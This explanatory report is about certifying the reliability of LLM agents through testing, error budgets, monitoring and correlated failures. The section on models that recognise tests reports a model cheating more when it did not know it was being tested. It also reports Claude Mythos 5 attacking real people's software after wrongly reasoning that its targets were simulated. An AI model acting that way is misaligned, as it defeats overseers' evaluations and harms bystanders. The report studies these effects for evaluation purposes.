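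The inputs come from a graph whose nodes contain text and whose edges connect related nodes. In one example, each node is a question that might draw out a dangerous answer. The program picks a question at random, then a related one, then another related to the second, and asks all three in one conversation. It returns 1 only if a judge finds every answer safe. The tester assigns a weight to each node, so a reader of the specification can work out how likely each conversation is.

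A shop whose agent handles refunds could write a program that generates claims by drawing a product, a type of damage and a number of days since delivery, with weights taken from last year's claims. The certificate might then be "with 95% confidence, the agent resolves between 88% and 93% of claims drawn from this program". The certificate covers the average over those claims, not each one, and excludes any message the program cannot produce. It also relies on the judge, whose errors Lumos does not correct.

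Chaudhary and colleagues require external tools to be "stateless and immutable" so that the runs are independent and identically distributed. Such tools carry nothing over between runs and always respond to the same input with the same probabilities. A refund agent's order database doesn't meet this requirement, because it changes when the agent pays a claim, so the tester has to restore it before every run.

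Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to find high failure rates in two models. Qwen-VL, which interprets images, gave a safe response at most 10% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information in response to adversarial prompts. For the second result, they combined Lumos with BEAVER, which bounds the failure probability on each prompt. These findings justify rejecting the models for those inputs, but the 24% comes from adversarial prompts and does not estimate how often ordinary users would see a leak.

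### What a certificate loses when something changes

Suppose the shop's agent fails at different rates on three kinds of message, and fraud attempts become more common after the test:

| Kind of message | Failure rate | Share in the test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 0.5% | 80% | 72% |
| Late deliveries | 1% | 19% | 18% |
| Suspected fraud | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.69% | 1.54% |

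The agent has not changed, but its failure rate now exceeds a 1% tolerance. If the shop measured the failure rate for each group of messages separately, it can recalculate the overall rate from the groups' new shares without running the agent again. This works as long as the messages within each group stay similar, and it would not cover a new type of fraud.

If the total variation distance between the tested and actual inputs is d, the failure rate can rise by at most d. In the table, d is 9 percentage points, while the failure rate rises by 0.85 points. This limit is too loose to support a 1% tolerance unless the inputs have barely changed.

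A new model version removes the guarantee, although the old results may still be a reasonable forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT conversations. The rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. For a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes in system prompts may explain some of that variation, but a team that retests only when the model's name changes could miss it.

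Tools can also change without notice. If the payment service starts returning a vaguer error message, the agent may resend commands it would previously have checked. The tested agent included the old service, so the shop has in effect deployed a different agent. A certificate should also list the tool versions and expire when a tool changes.

### Models that recognise tests

A test with realistic messages can still fail to predict behaviour in use if the model detects that it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described results from its tests of unreleased models. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs the reasoning of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 included the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure does not measure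 how often the model behaved differently as a result.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which telling a model it was being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that made cheating easy, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Both conditions were tests, so neither measured how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

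More samples cannot repair such a difference. If the agent fails at rate f_test in tests and f_use in use, the expected squared error of a test with n independent runs, taken as an estimate of f_use, is

(f_test − f_use)² + f_test(1 − f_test)/n.

Only the second term depends on n. Suppose the two rates were 7% and 34%. The sampling error would be about 0.8 percentage points after 1,000 runs and about 0.03 after a million, but the estimate would still be 27 points too low. The extra runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

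The error can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Models also misjudge whether a situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

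Developers rarely report how much evaluation awareness changes test results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which reviewers examined the model's internal activity during audits. The reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the measured failure rate for evaluation awareness as they can for a judge's errors.

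A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, simple classifiers could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model voices suspicion in tests and in real use, but cautions that a lack of voiced suspicion is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

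### Replaying real conversations

One way to make tests more representative is to build them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A grader model then checks these responses for misbehaviour. The rate of each kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of its rate after release, which the developer can later compare with actual use.

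Replaying conversations makes tests much harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The conventional tests and real use are therefore at least 0.93 apart in total variation, so the general limit above permits almost any difference in failure rates. Replayed conversations were labelled as tests at nearly the same rate as real ones, and the model voiced suspicion in them at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

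The forecasts were informative but rough, generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. Among categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming no change. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, so a safety factor of five would have been far too small.

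Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Tools make these differences worse, because replaying a refund would need the order database as it was that day, and letting an untested agent use the live database could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for coding tasks. When that model had access to past tool results and the right version of the code, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair was right only about half the time.

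The agreement between forecast and outcome does not validate the graders. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a consistent grading mistake would affect both rates and go unnoticed. Replays also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

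Outsiders seldom have access to private conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is encouraging for chatbots, but Williams and colleagues did not test whether public data works as well for agents that use tools.

### Monitoring after release

The shop can also keep sampling real tasks after release, which removes the gap between tested and actual inputs. People label a random share of each day's tasks, and a sequential test raises an alarm if failures become too frequent. Unlike a certificate issued before release, this monitoring can detect changes in the users, the model and the tools.

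Its main limit is that failures have to happen before anyone can count them. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, people label 100 of them, and the failure rate jumps from 0.5% to 2%. Even if Wald's test starts on the day of the jump, it needs about 200 labels on average to detect the increase. In those two days, the agent fails about 4,000 times. If the shop had given a new version only 1% of the tasks at first, and labelled 100 of those each day, the same test would have caught the problem after about 40 failures.

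Automatic measures can cover every task, but they are less direct. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a drift score as

D = 0.6 × (weighted share of constraints broken) + 0.4 × JSD(recent actions, baseline actions),

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part needs no judge, only a record of how often the agent took each action in a good reference session. But a holiday rush can change those frequencies when nothing is wrong. An agent that starts refunding the wrong customers as often as it used to refund the right ones would leave them unchanged.

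Judges of real use also make mistakes, and a language model can be as unreliable a judge after release as before it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. A shop that relies on monitoring therefore needs to keep checking its judge against fresh human labels, including labels on runs that the judge did not flag.

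## How tolerances add up along a chain of calls

The tolerances and tests described so far mostly concern whole tasks, but developers usually change an agent one call at a time and would like to test it that way too. An error budget divides a task's tolerance among its calls. Each call's share depends on how fast deviations accumulate along the chain.

### Replacing the calls one at a time

The refund agent and a reference chain make the same four calls: record, policy, "decide" and payment. Suppose that on every input, the output distribution of the agent's call i is within total variation distance eᵢ of the reference's. We can turn the reference chain into the agent by replacing its calls with the agent's one at a time, starting with the last.

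- Replacing the fourth call leaves the first three alone, so the fourth call's inputs have the same distribution as before. The distribution over whole runs therefore changes by at most e₄.
- When we replace the third call, the chains before and after the replacement both end with the agent's payment call. A coupling can make their third outputs agree with probability at least 1 − e₃. When those outputs agree, the two payment calls have identical inputs and can give identical outputs, so the change is at most e₃.
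- By the same reasoning, replacing the second and first calls adds at most e₂ and e₁.

The agent's runs are therefore within e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ of the reference's. A single coupling of the two complete chains gives a slightly better bound. As long as the chains have agreed so far, their next outputs agree with probability at least 1 − eᵢ, so for n calls

distance ≤ 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

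If the four distances are 0.5%, 0.1%, 1.2% and 0.2%, the sum is 2.0% and the product form gives 1.99%. The difference matters only in long chains. For 100 calls at 1% each, the product form gives 63% and the sum gives a useless 100%. Both bounds also cover the tools if the tools respond the same way to the same history in both chains.

If the reference never fails, the agent's failure probability is at most this distance. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because if an agent crashes with probability eᵢ at call i and otherwise copies the reference, its distance from the reference exactly equals the product-form bound.

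### When eᵢ is an average over inputs

Nobody can test a call on every input, so a measured eᵢ is usually an average. The sum bound still holds if the average is over the inputs that the reference chain would give that call. In the replacement argument, every call before the replaced one belongs to the reference, so the replaced call receives only these inputs.

The product bound can fail. Suppose the reference's first call records half of all claims as "cracked" and half as "dented". The agent's first call garbles a fifth of the "cracked" records, so its distance from the reference is 0.10. Its second call handles "cracked" records perfectly but gets a fifth of the "dented" ones wrong, so its average distance is also 0.10. The two errors never occur in the same run, so 20% of runs go wrong, more than the 19% given by the product bound.

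An average also leaves the agent free to do anything on inputs that the reference never produces. For example, the policy call might be perfect on every well-formed record but fail on every garbled one. Once the first call garbles a record, the run counts as different from the reference, so the bound on whole runs still holds. But that bound doesn't limit how much harm the agent does during the rest of the run.

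### Damage that grows with the square of the length

That harm can grow much faster than the chance of a first mistake. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Recordings of a good driver include few examples of getting back onto the road. After one mistake, a program trained on them may be in a situation the recordings don't cover, and make another.

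Suppose an agent updates 100 stock records in turn, and while it is still on track, each call departs from the reference with probability 0.1%. The chance that it has departed by the t-th record is at most 0.1% × t. If a departure means reading from the wrong row from then on, every later record is wrong too. The expected number of wrong records is then at most

0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05.

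With 200 records the limit is 20.1, about four times as high. For n records it is e × n(n + 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell's theorem also gives a limit that is quadratic in n. If each step can cost at most 1, the copy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most n²e.

The sum bound is consistent with this squared growth because it limits the probability that a run contains any departure, which is still at most 10% for 100 records. A tolerance on the share of failed runs therefore accumulates linearly at worst, while a tolerance on the number of wrong records, or the money lost, can accumulate quadratically. If the agent recovers within five records of each departure, the expected number of wrong records is at most about 0.5, and growth is linear again.

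### Chains that forget their mistakes

In some chains the error in the final output stops growing altogether. Let c be the largest total variation distance between a call's output distributions on any two inputs. If c is below 1, the call partly forgets its input, because even very different inputs lead to overlapping outputs. Let dₙ be the distance between the agent's and the reference's outputs after n calls. The next call shrinks the existing distance by at least the factor c and adds a new deviation of at most e, so

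dₙ₊₁ ≤ c × dₙ + e.

Because the distance starts at zero, dₙ is at most e(1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹), which is less than e/(1 − c). With e = 1% and c = 0.8, the final output is never more than 5% from the reference's, however long the chain is.

But a chain like this also loses the information in its starting message. After 20 calls with c = 0.8, the final outputs for two different starting messages are at most 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, apart, so the agent would give almost the same answer to every customer. The bound is useful only if each call rereads the original request and we measure c with that request held fixed.

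Most agents append every output to a growing transcript, which tends to keep c close to 1. A wrong order number, for example, is still in the transcript twenty calls later. Having each call look up the order in the database could lower c, because the correct number could then replace the wrong one. The bound also covers only the final output. If the agent sends a payment to the wrong customer at step three, a correct final message doesn't reverse it.

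### Adding up relative entropy

When the deviations are small shifts in the probabilities of common outputs, relative entropy can give a much better bound than adding distances. The relative entropy between whole runs equals the sum of the relative entropies of the calls, each averaged over the inputs the agent produces. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into a distance:

total variation ≤ √(relative entropy / 2).

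Suppose each of 100 calls has a relative entropy of 0.0002 from the reference. The total is 0.02, so the distance between whole runs is at most √0.01 = 0.1. Converting each call's relative entropy to a distance before adding gives √0.0001 = 0.01 per call and a total of 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

The saving is visible with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Its total variation distance from a fair coin is 0.01, and its relative entropy is 0.0002 per toss. Over 100 tosses, the expected number of heads is 51 instead of 50, but the standard deviation is about 5, so the total variation distance between the two distributions over sequences is only about 0.08. A step-by-step coupling gives a bound of 0.63, because it counts two sequences as different if they disagree on any toss, which happens in 63% of pairs.

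Relative entropy does not help with rare failures, because the agent's relative entropy from the reference is infinite if the agent sometimes crashes and the reference never does. For version B of the "decide" call against version A, the relative entropy of 0.0099 gives a distance of at most 0.070, although the true distance is 0.020. The entropy bound becomes tighter than the product bound only at about 17 such calls. A shop could therefore use relative entropy to check that a compressed model still writes much like the original, but should add up the probabilities of forbidden payments.

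### Which ways of combining calls keep the sum bound

Agents also branch, loop and run calls in parallel. In *Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016) worked out how each of these operations affects the bisimulation metric, which accumulates differences along a run. They call an operator non-expansive if the distance between two combined systems is at most the sum of the distances between their parts. The table gives their bounds without discounting, for parts with distances d₁ = 0.01 and d₂ = 0.03.

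| How the system uses its parts | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one part or the other | larger of d₁ and d₂ | 0.030 |
| Runs both, in sequence or side by side | 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | 0.040 |
| Repeats the first part ten times | 1 − (1 − d₁)¹⁰ | 0.096 |
| Starts copies of the first part, stopping after each with probability ¼ | d₁ / (1 − ¾(1 − d₁)) | 0.039 |
| Repeats the first part forever | 1 | 1 |

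Only the operators in the first two rows are non-expansive, since the others run one part many times. A loop of n rounds can multiply the distance between two versions of its body by up to n. Starting copies at random multiplies the distance by about the average number of copies, here four. Gebler and colleagues also prove that these bounds are tight, meaning that each bound is attained by some pair of systems.

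An endless loop has no useful undiscounted bound, for the same reason that an agent that may crash at every step has none. With a discount factor λ below 1, the distance stays below d/(1 − λ). The bound for forgetful chains has the same form with c in place of λ, but c is a property of the agent, while λ is a weight the analyst chooses.

The distance can grow faster when calls branch than when they run in a loop. Gebler and colleagues analyse an operator that splits a process into two copies, each of which can split again, so there are 2ᵏ copies after k rounds. If each copy differs from its reference with probability 0.001, the distance after ten rounds is 64%. An agent that delegates to two sub-agents, which each delegate to two more, has this structure.

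The reason a copied process counts twice is that each copy makes its own random choices. Gebler and Tini show this with a process that deviates with probability ε. Two copies both behave correctly with probability (1 − ε)², so the pair deviates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)². Their general bound is

1 − (1 − ε₁)^m₁ × (1 − ε₂)^m₂ × …,

where mᵢ counts how many copies of component i the system makes, including copies of copies. A component that the system never uses has m = 0 and costs nothing.

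In an agent, the deviation grows with the number of draws from the model, regardless of how many prompts each drawn text appears in. If the policy call and the "decide" call each use a fresh summary of the customer's message from the model, there are two chances of a bad summary, and a 1% deviation becomes 1.99%. If the control code requests one summary and pastes it into both prompts, there is only one chance, though a bad summary then affects both calls.

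These theorems differ from an agent's error budget in two ways that could mislead an engineer. First, in the operator for running processes in sequence, the first process signals that it has finished but passes no text to the second. An agent's calls do pass text, so the engineer needs the replacement argument, with eᵢ covering every input or the right average. The second difference is the choice of distance. Gebler and Tini note that under approximate bisimulation, the distance for two processes run in sequence is only the larger of their two separate distances, so that measure cannot supply an error budget for whole runs.

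### A square-root bound for tool calls

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to show slower growth. It studies agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. Each response gets a distortion score between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, half of this score depends on how well the facts in the response match a reference, and half on how similar the response and the reference are in meaning. D(T) is the total distortion over T calls.

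The proof by Fan and colleagues uses a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Here the sequence is the best forecast of D(T) after each call, which is a martingale however good or bad the agent is. They assume that a response's influence on later ones shrinks by a constant factor with each call, which limits how much a single call can change the forecast. A standard inequality then shows that D(T) rarely exceeds its mean by more than a multiple of √T.

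The mean grows in proportion to T, as Fan and colleagues state. After ten calls, it was 5.26 for the model Qwen2-7B, or about 0.5 per call, and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B. The square-root bound therefore means that long runs have similar totals, but those totals can all be high. D(T) can never exceed T, because each call adds at most 1 by definition. This alone rules out exponential growth in errors, which Fan and colleagues present as a conclusion from their result.

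The bound is also very loose. When influence fades by a factor of 0.7 per call, the theorem allows a deviation of about 34 above the mean after ten calls at 95% confidence, although the total cannot exceed 10. For their plots, Fan and colleagues replace the theorem's constant of 17.8 with a calibrated value of 0.096. Even then, their printed formula gives a deviation of 8.1, which still exceeds 10 when added to the measured mean. The actual standard deviation across 50 chains was 0.34.

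Fan and colleagues report that giving more weight to similarity of meaning reduces distortion by 80%, but that weight is part of the formula that measures distortion, so changing it doesn't make the agent more accurate. They also recommend checking the agent's information against an authoritative source about every nine calls, because 0.7⁹ is below 5%. However, 0.7 is the value they used to generate the test chains. If a wrong order number stays in an agent's transcript, it may affect later calls for much longer.

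### A budget for the refund agent

A shop that tolerates failure in 1% of refund tasks can allow each of the four calls a failure rate of 0.25%. The product form would allow 0.251%, which makes no practical difference. By the zero-failure rule, 299 clean runs of the whole agent support the 1% limit with 95% confidence, but each call needs 1,197 clean tests to support its 0.25% limit with the same confidence. If the shop also divides the 5% risk of error among the four calls, each needs 98.75% confidence, which takes 1,751 clean tests.

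The shop needs to divide the risk among the calls if it computes an upper limit for each call and adds the four limits. Each limit may be too low 5% of the time, so their sum could be too low up to 20% of the time. The shop doesn't need to divide the risk if it fixes the limit of 0.25% beforehand and accepts the agent only when all four calls pass. An agent that fails in more than 1% of tasks must then have at least one call over the limit, and that call passes its test at most 5% of the time.

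If the shop needs only to limit the failure rate of the whole task, 299 clean tests of each call are enough. Let fᵢ be the chance that call i fails on inputs produced by correct earlier calls, and count a task as failed if any call fails. The agent then fails a task with probability F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)(1 − f₄). If the tests are independent, the probability that all 4 × 299 are clean is (1 − F)²⁹⁹, the same as the probability that 299 complete runs are all clean.

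The last column of this table is for a good agent that fails 0.1% of tasks, with failures spread equally over the four calls.

| Test plan, with no failures allowed | Model calls | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 complete runs | 1,196 | 74% |
| 299 tests of each call | 1,196 | 74% |
| 1,197 tests of each call | 4,788 | 30% |
| 1,751 tests of each call | 7,004 | 17% |

The two larger plans establish the stronger claim that every call is within 0.25%. A shop that uses either plan without needing that claim does four to six times as much testing and rejects most good agents.

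Testing complete runs has other advantages. Each call gets the kind of inputs it will get in use, and the shop needs to judge only the final result. Testing single calls requires a way to judge every call and a supply of correct inputs, perhaps from records that people have checked. It also counts mistakes that a later call would have repaired, so it can make the agent look worse than it is.

Tests of single calls help locate a fault, and they can save work after a change. If the shop changes only the payment call, which comes last, it can combine 299 new tests of that call with the old results for the other three. A change to an earlier call may alter the inputs of later calls, which would then need new tests too.

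Equal budgets are rarely the cheapest. A call needs about 3/eᵢ clean tests, and the total cost is lowest when each call's budget is proportional to the square root of the cost of one test. Suppose each test of the "decide" call costs $4 because a person has to judge it, while each test of the other calls costs $0.25. The cheapest division gives "decide" 0.57% and the others 0.14% each. The tests then cost about $3,660, compared with $5,690 for equal budgets.

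The sum bound allows for the worst case, in which no two calls fail in the same run. If the calls tend to fail on the same tasks, the true failure rate is lower than the sum, and measuring the calls together can give a tighter bound.

### Calibrating the stages together

Three papers from 2026 apply this idea to conformal prediction, which makes a model return a set of answers instead of one. The "decide" call might return "full refund or pass to a person". The method scores how poorly each possible answer fits and includes every answer whose score is below a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff from examples with known answers, so that the set contains the correct answer in at least a target share of cases, such as 90%. If three stages each contain the correct answer in exactly 90% of cases and their errors are independent, all three sets contain it only about 73% of the time.

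*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates all stages at once by keeping only the worst stage score for each example. Every stage is within a common cutoff exactly when the worst score is, so a single cutoff controls the whole chain. Kotte tested this on a system that finds names in news text, links each to a knowledge base entry, and assigns it one of 18 types. The table shows how often all three stages were within their cutoffs.

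| Target | Each stage calibrated separately | Budget divided equally | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

At the 90% target, the average set contained 1.083 answers under all three methods, so Kotte describes PASC's higher coverage as a pure gain. This is open to doubt because PASC's 96.4% coverage is far above the paper's own theoretical limit of about 90.1% with 1,000 calibration examples. The usual proof of this limit assumes that no two examples have the same score, so many tied scores could explain the excess. Ties could also explain why PASC's cutoff was the same on all five random splits of the data. The shortfall at the 80% target could be chance, since the test set had only 500 examples.

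A more serious problem is that the scores, as Kotte describes them, depend on how confident each model is in its top answer, not on whether that answer is correct. The 96.4% would then be the share of texts on which all three models were confident enough. When Kotte applied the same cutoffs to Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles, coverage rose to 100%, which is hard to believe as a measure of correctness on unfamiliar text. The theorem about the worst score is sound, but this experiment gives little evidence of how much it would help a real chain.

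PASC also needs every stage's scores on the same examples, which a shop may not have if its calls come from different suppliers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) covers stages that nobody can recalibrate. Li proves that the sum bound holds however the stages' failures depend on each other. The product bound also requires each stage's limit to hold given that all earlier stages succeeded, and the example with "cracked" and "dented" records violates that condition.

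Li tested a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, using six open models and two datasets. Measuring failures of the whole chain directly gave a limit 13.7% lower than dividing the failure budget equally between the stages, or roughly 8.6% instead of 10%. When the sample was too small, direct measurement gave a worse limit than equal division because its uncertainty outweighed the gain. Combining separate certificates with a measured overlap between the stages' failures lowered the limit by only 0.6% on average. Adding the budgets therefore seems good enough if a team can't measure the whole chain.

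None of this protects against a change in inputs. When Li calibrated a classifier on one dataset and used it on the other, its answer sets never contained the correct answer, even where the model's top answer was right in up to 78% of cases.

These methods also give a weaker guarantee than the zero-failure rule, which gives 95% confidence. Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average over repeated calibrations, not for the particular cutoff the shop uses. With 1,000 calibration examples and no ties, the coverage of a single calibrated system typically varies by about one percentage point and is below 90% almost half the time. To be 95% sure of its limit, a shop has to choose a more cautious cutoff or test the finished system on fresh examples.

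In a cascade, a cheap model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to more expensive models. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that at most one stage accepts each question. The stages' contributions therefore add up to the exact total rate of wrong accepted answers, not just an upper bound on it. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, it contributes 2% to that total, although its own error rate is 20%.

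Sun and colleagues compared ways of dividing the error budget in a three-model cascade on three standard question sets. Dividing it according to each model's cost gave 10.6% to 46.7% more accuracy per unit of cost than dividing it equally. But the total budget allowed the cascade to accept wrong answers on 45% of questions, so the result may not carry over to a tolerance of 1%. The refund agent also isn't a cascade, since all four of its calls have to succeed.

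## Failures that coincide across components

Adding error budgets is safe however the calls' failures are related, but engineers often multiply success rates instead. If two agents each succeed on 90% of tasks, multiplying gives an 81% chance that both succeed and a 1% chance that both fail. These figures are right only if the failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

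Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Six Sigma Agent* that model calls fail independently. Their system makes up to 13 calls for each step and takes the majority answer. From calls that each err 5% of the time, they derive an error rate of 3.4 per million, and they justify the assumption by giving each call a different random seed. Different seeds make the draws independent on any one task, but the same tasks are hard for every call to a given model. If a model always fails on one task in twenty and never on the others, all 13 calls fail together on 5% of tasks.

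Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors, ρp + (1 − ρ) × (the error rate under independence), where p is one call's error rate and ρ is the correlation between two calls' errors. They report a ρ of about 0.08 between models from different families. With that ρ and a p of 5%, the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the claimed rate. They put the highest tolerable correlation at about 0.99 for 11 calls, but solving their formula for that limit gives about 0.00005 even with 13 calls.

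### The error equals the covariance

Let h₁ be 1 if the first component succeeds on a task and 0 if it fails, and define h₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the success rates p₁ and p₂. The product h₁h₂ is 1 only when both succeed, so its average is the probability that both succeed. The covariance is the average of (h₁ − p₁)(h₂ − p₂). Multiplying this out gives the average of h₁h₂ minus p₁p₂, so

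P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(h₁, h₂).

For failures, we replace each h with 1 − h. Both deviations change sign, so their product stays the same, and

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov(h₁, h₂).

Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of tasks, and both fail on 6%. The covariance of their failures is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. If the task needs both agents, it succeeds 86% of the time, which is higher than the 81% found by multiplying their success rates. If the second agent is a backup, the pair fails 6% of the time, which is six times the 1% found by multiplying their failure rates.

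A negative covariance reverses both errors. In the earlier example of "cracked" and "dented" records, the covariance was −0.01, so the chain's success rate was slightly lower than the product.

### Two agents on 18,000 tasks

Bhardwaj's original rule for chaining agents that meet (p, δ, k)-satisfaction multiplies their probabilities and explicitly requires independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that condition in August 2026. In their main experiment, one agent handed its output to another, and both had to satisfy their contracts. The short retail and finance tasks included order arithmetic, refund rules and transaction limits. Fixed code scored every answer. The researchers set the hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting results, but the only record of this is in their own code repository.

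The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing was tested on 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Neither failed | Joint failures expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 879 |
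| Same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 1,196 |
| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 839 |

With the same model, at least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 90.0% of those. Both agents succeeded on 59.7% of all tasks, whereas the product of their success rates is 38.1%. Both failed on 36.3% of all tasks, whereas the product of their failure rates is 14.6%. Each difference is about 21.6 percentage points, which is the covariance of the two agents' success indicators.

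Using a different model for the second agent reduced the dependence between failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure dependence mainly by the odds ratio, the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by those odds when the first has succeeded. The ratio was 784 when both agents used the same model, 131 when the second used a smaller model from the same vendor, and 107 when it used a Google model. They chose this measure after seeing the data, but their preregistered measure was also significantly lower with the Google model than with the same model.

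Using a different model for the second agent brought only a small practical gain. Google's model failed on 87% of the tasks where the first agent failed, compared with 92% for a second copy of the first agent's model. At least one agent succeeded on 66.9% of tasks with the mixed pair and 63.7% with the identical pair.

In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received a bad output, so some of these joint failures could be a single mistake passed along. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran two smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's work. The agents' failures were again significantly more dependent when they shared a model than when they used different ones. In one of these experiments, two agents used the same model throughout while a third agent's model changed. The dependence between those two did not change significantly on any of five measures, so it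 is unlikely that some other difference between the conditions caused the result.

They had also predicted that, once the models differed, changing the vendor would reduce dependence further, but they found no consistent effect. In the handoff, the odds ratio fell from 131 to 107, which could have been due to chance. The fall in one of the smaller experiments could also have been due to chance. In the other, the odds ratio fell significantly but the overlap between the agents' failures did not. This is only weak evidence that the vendor doesn't matter, because each condition used a single model and Ministral 8B was much less accurate than the others.

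The dependence may be larger or smaller for other agents. The models were small, and their answers were limited to 160 tokens. If some tasks needed longer answers, any two agents would tend to fail on them together. The settings clearly caused trouble for at least one model, made by Meta, which returned empty answers on 1,352 of 2,000 tasks in a side experiment. The temperature was 0.2, which makes two copies of a model likely to give the same answer. An error in the scoring code would also have counted against both agents at once.

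Another side experiment used a stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent in the handoff. Grok 4.5 failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but the second agent, still Mistral Small, also failed on all 33.

### Shared errors in other studies

Other researchers have found that language models fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. Kohli found that question difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall from independent voting.

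The mean correlation between two models' errors in that study was 0.39. The design-effect formula used earlier for repeated runs gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2, so nine such models provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

Independent evidence also supports the finding that two copies of one model are especially alike. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated samples from one model with samples from different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 within the single model and 0.42 between different models.

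Using models from different companies seems to help only a little. On two sets of questions, Chen found average correlations of 0.53 and 0.40 within a model family, and 0.46 and 0.38 between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using over 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were picked at random. After accounting for the models' accuracy, coming from the same company raised the rate by about 2 percentage points on that set and 7 on another. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so upgrading both agents may not make them more independent.

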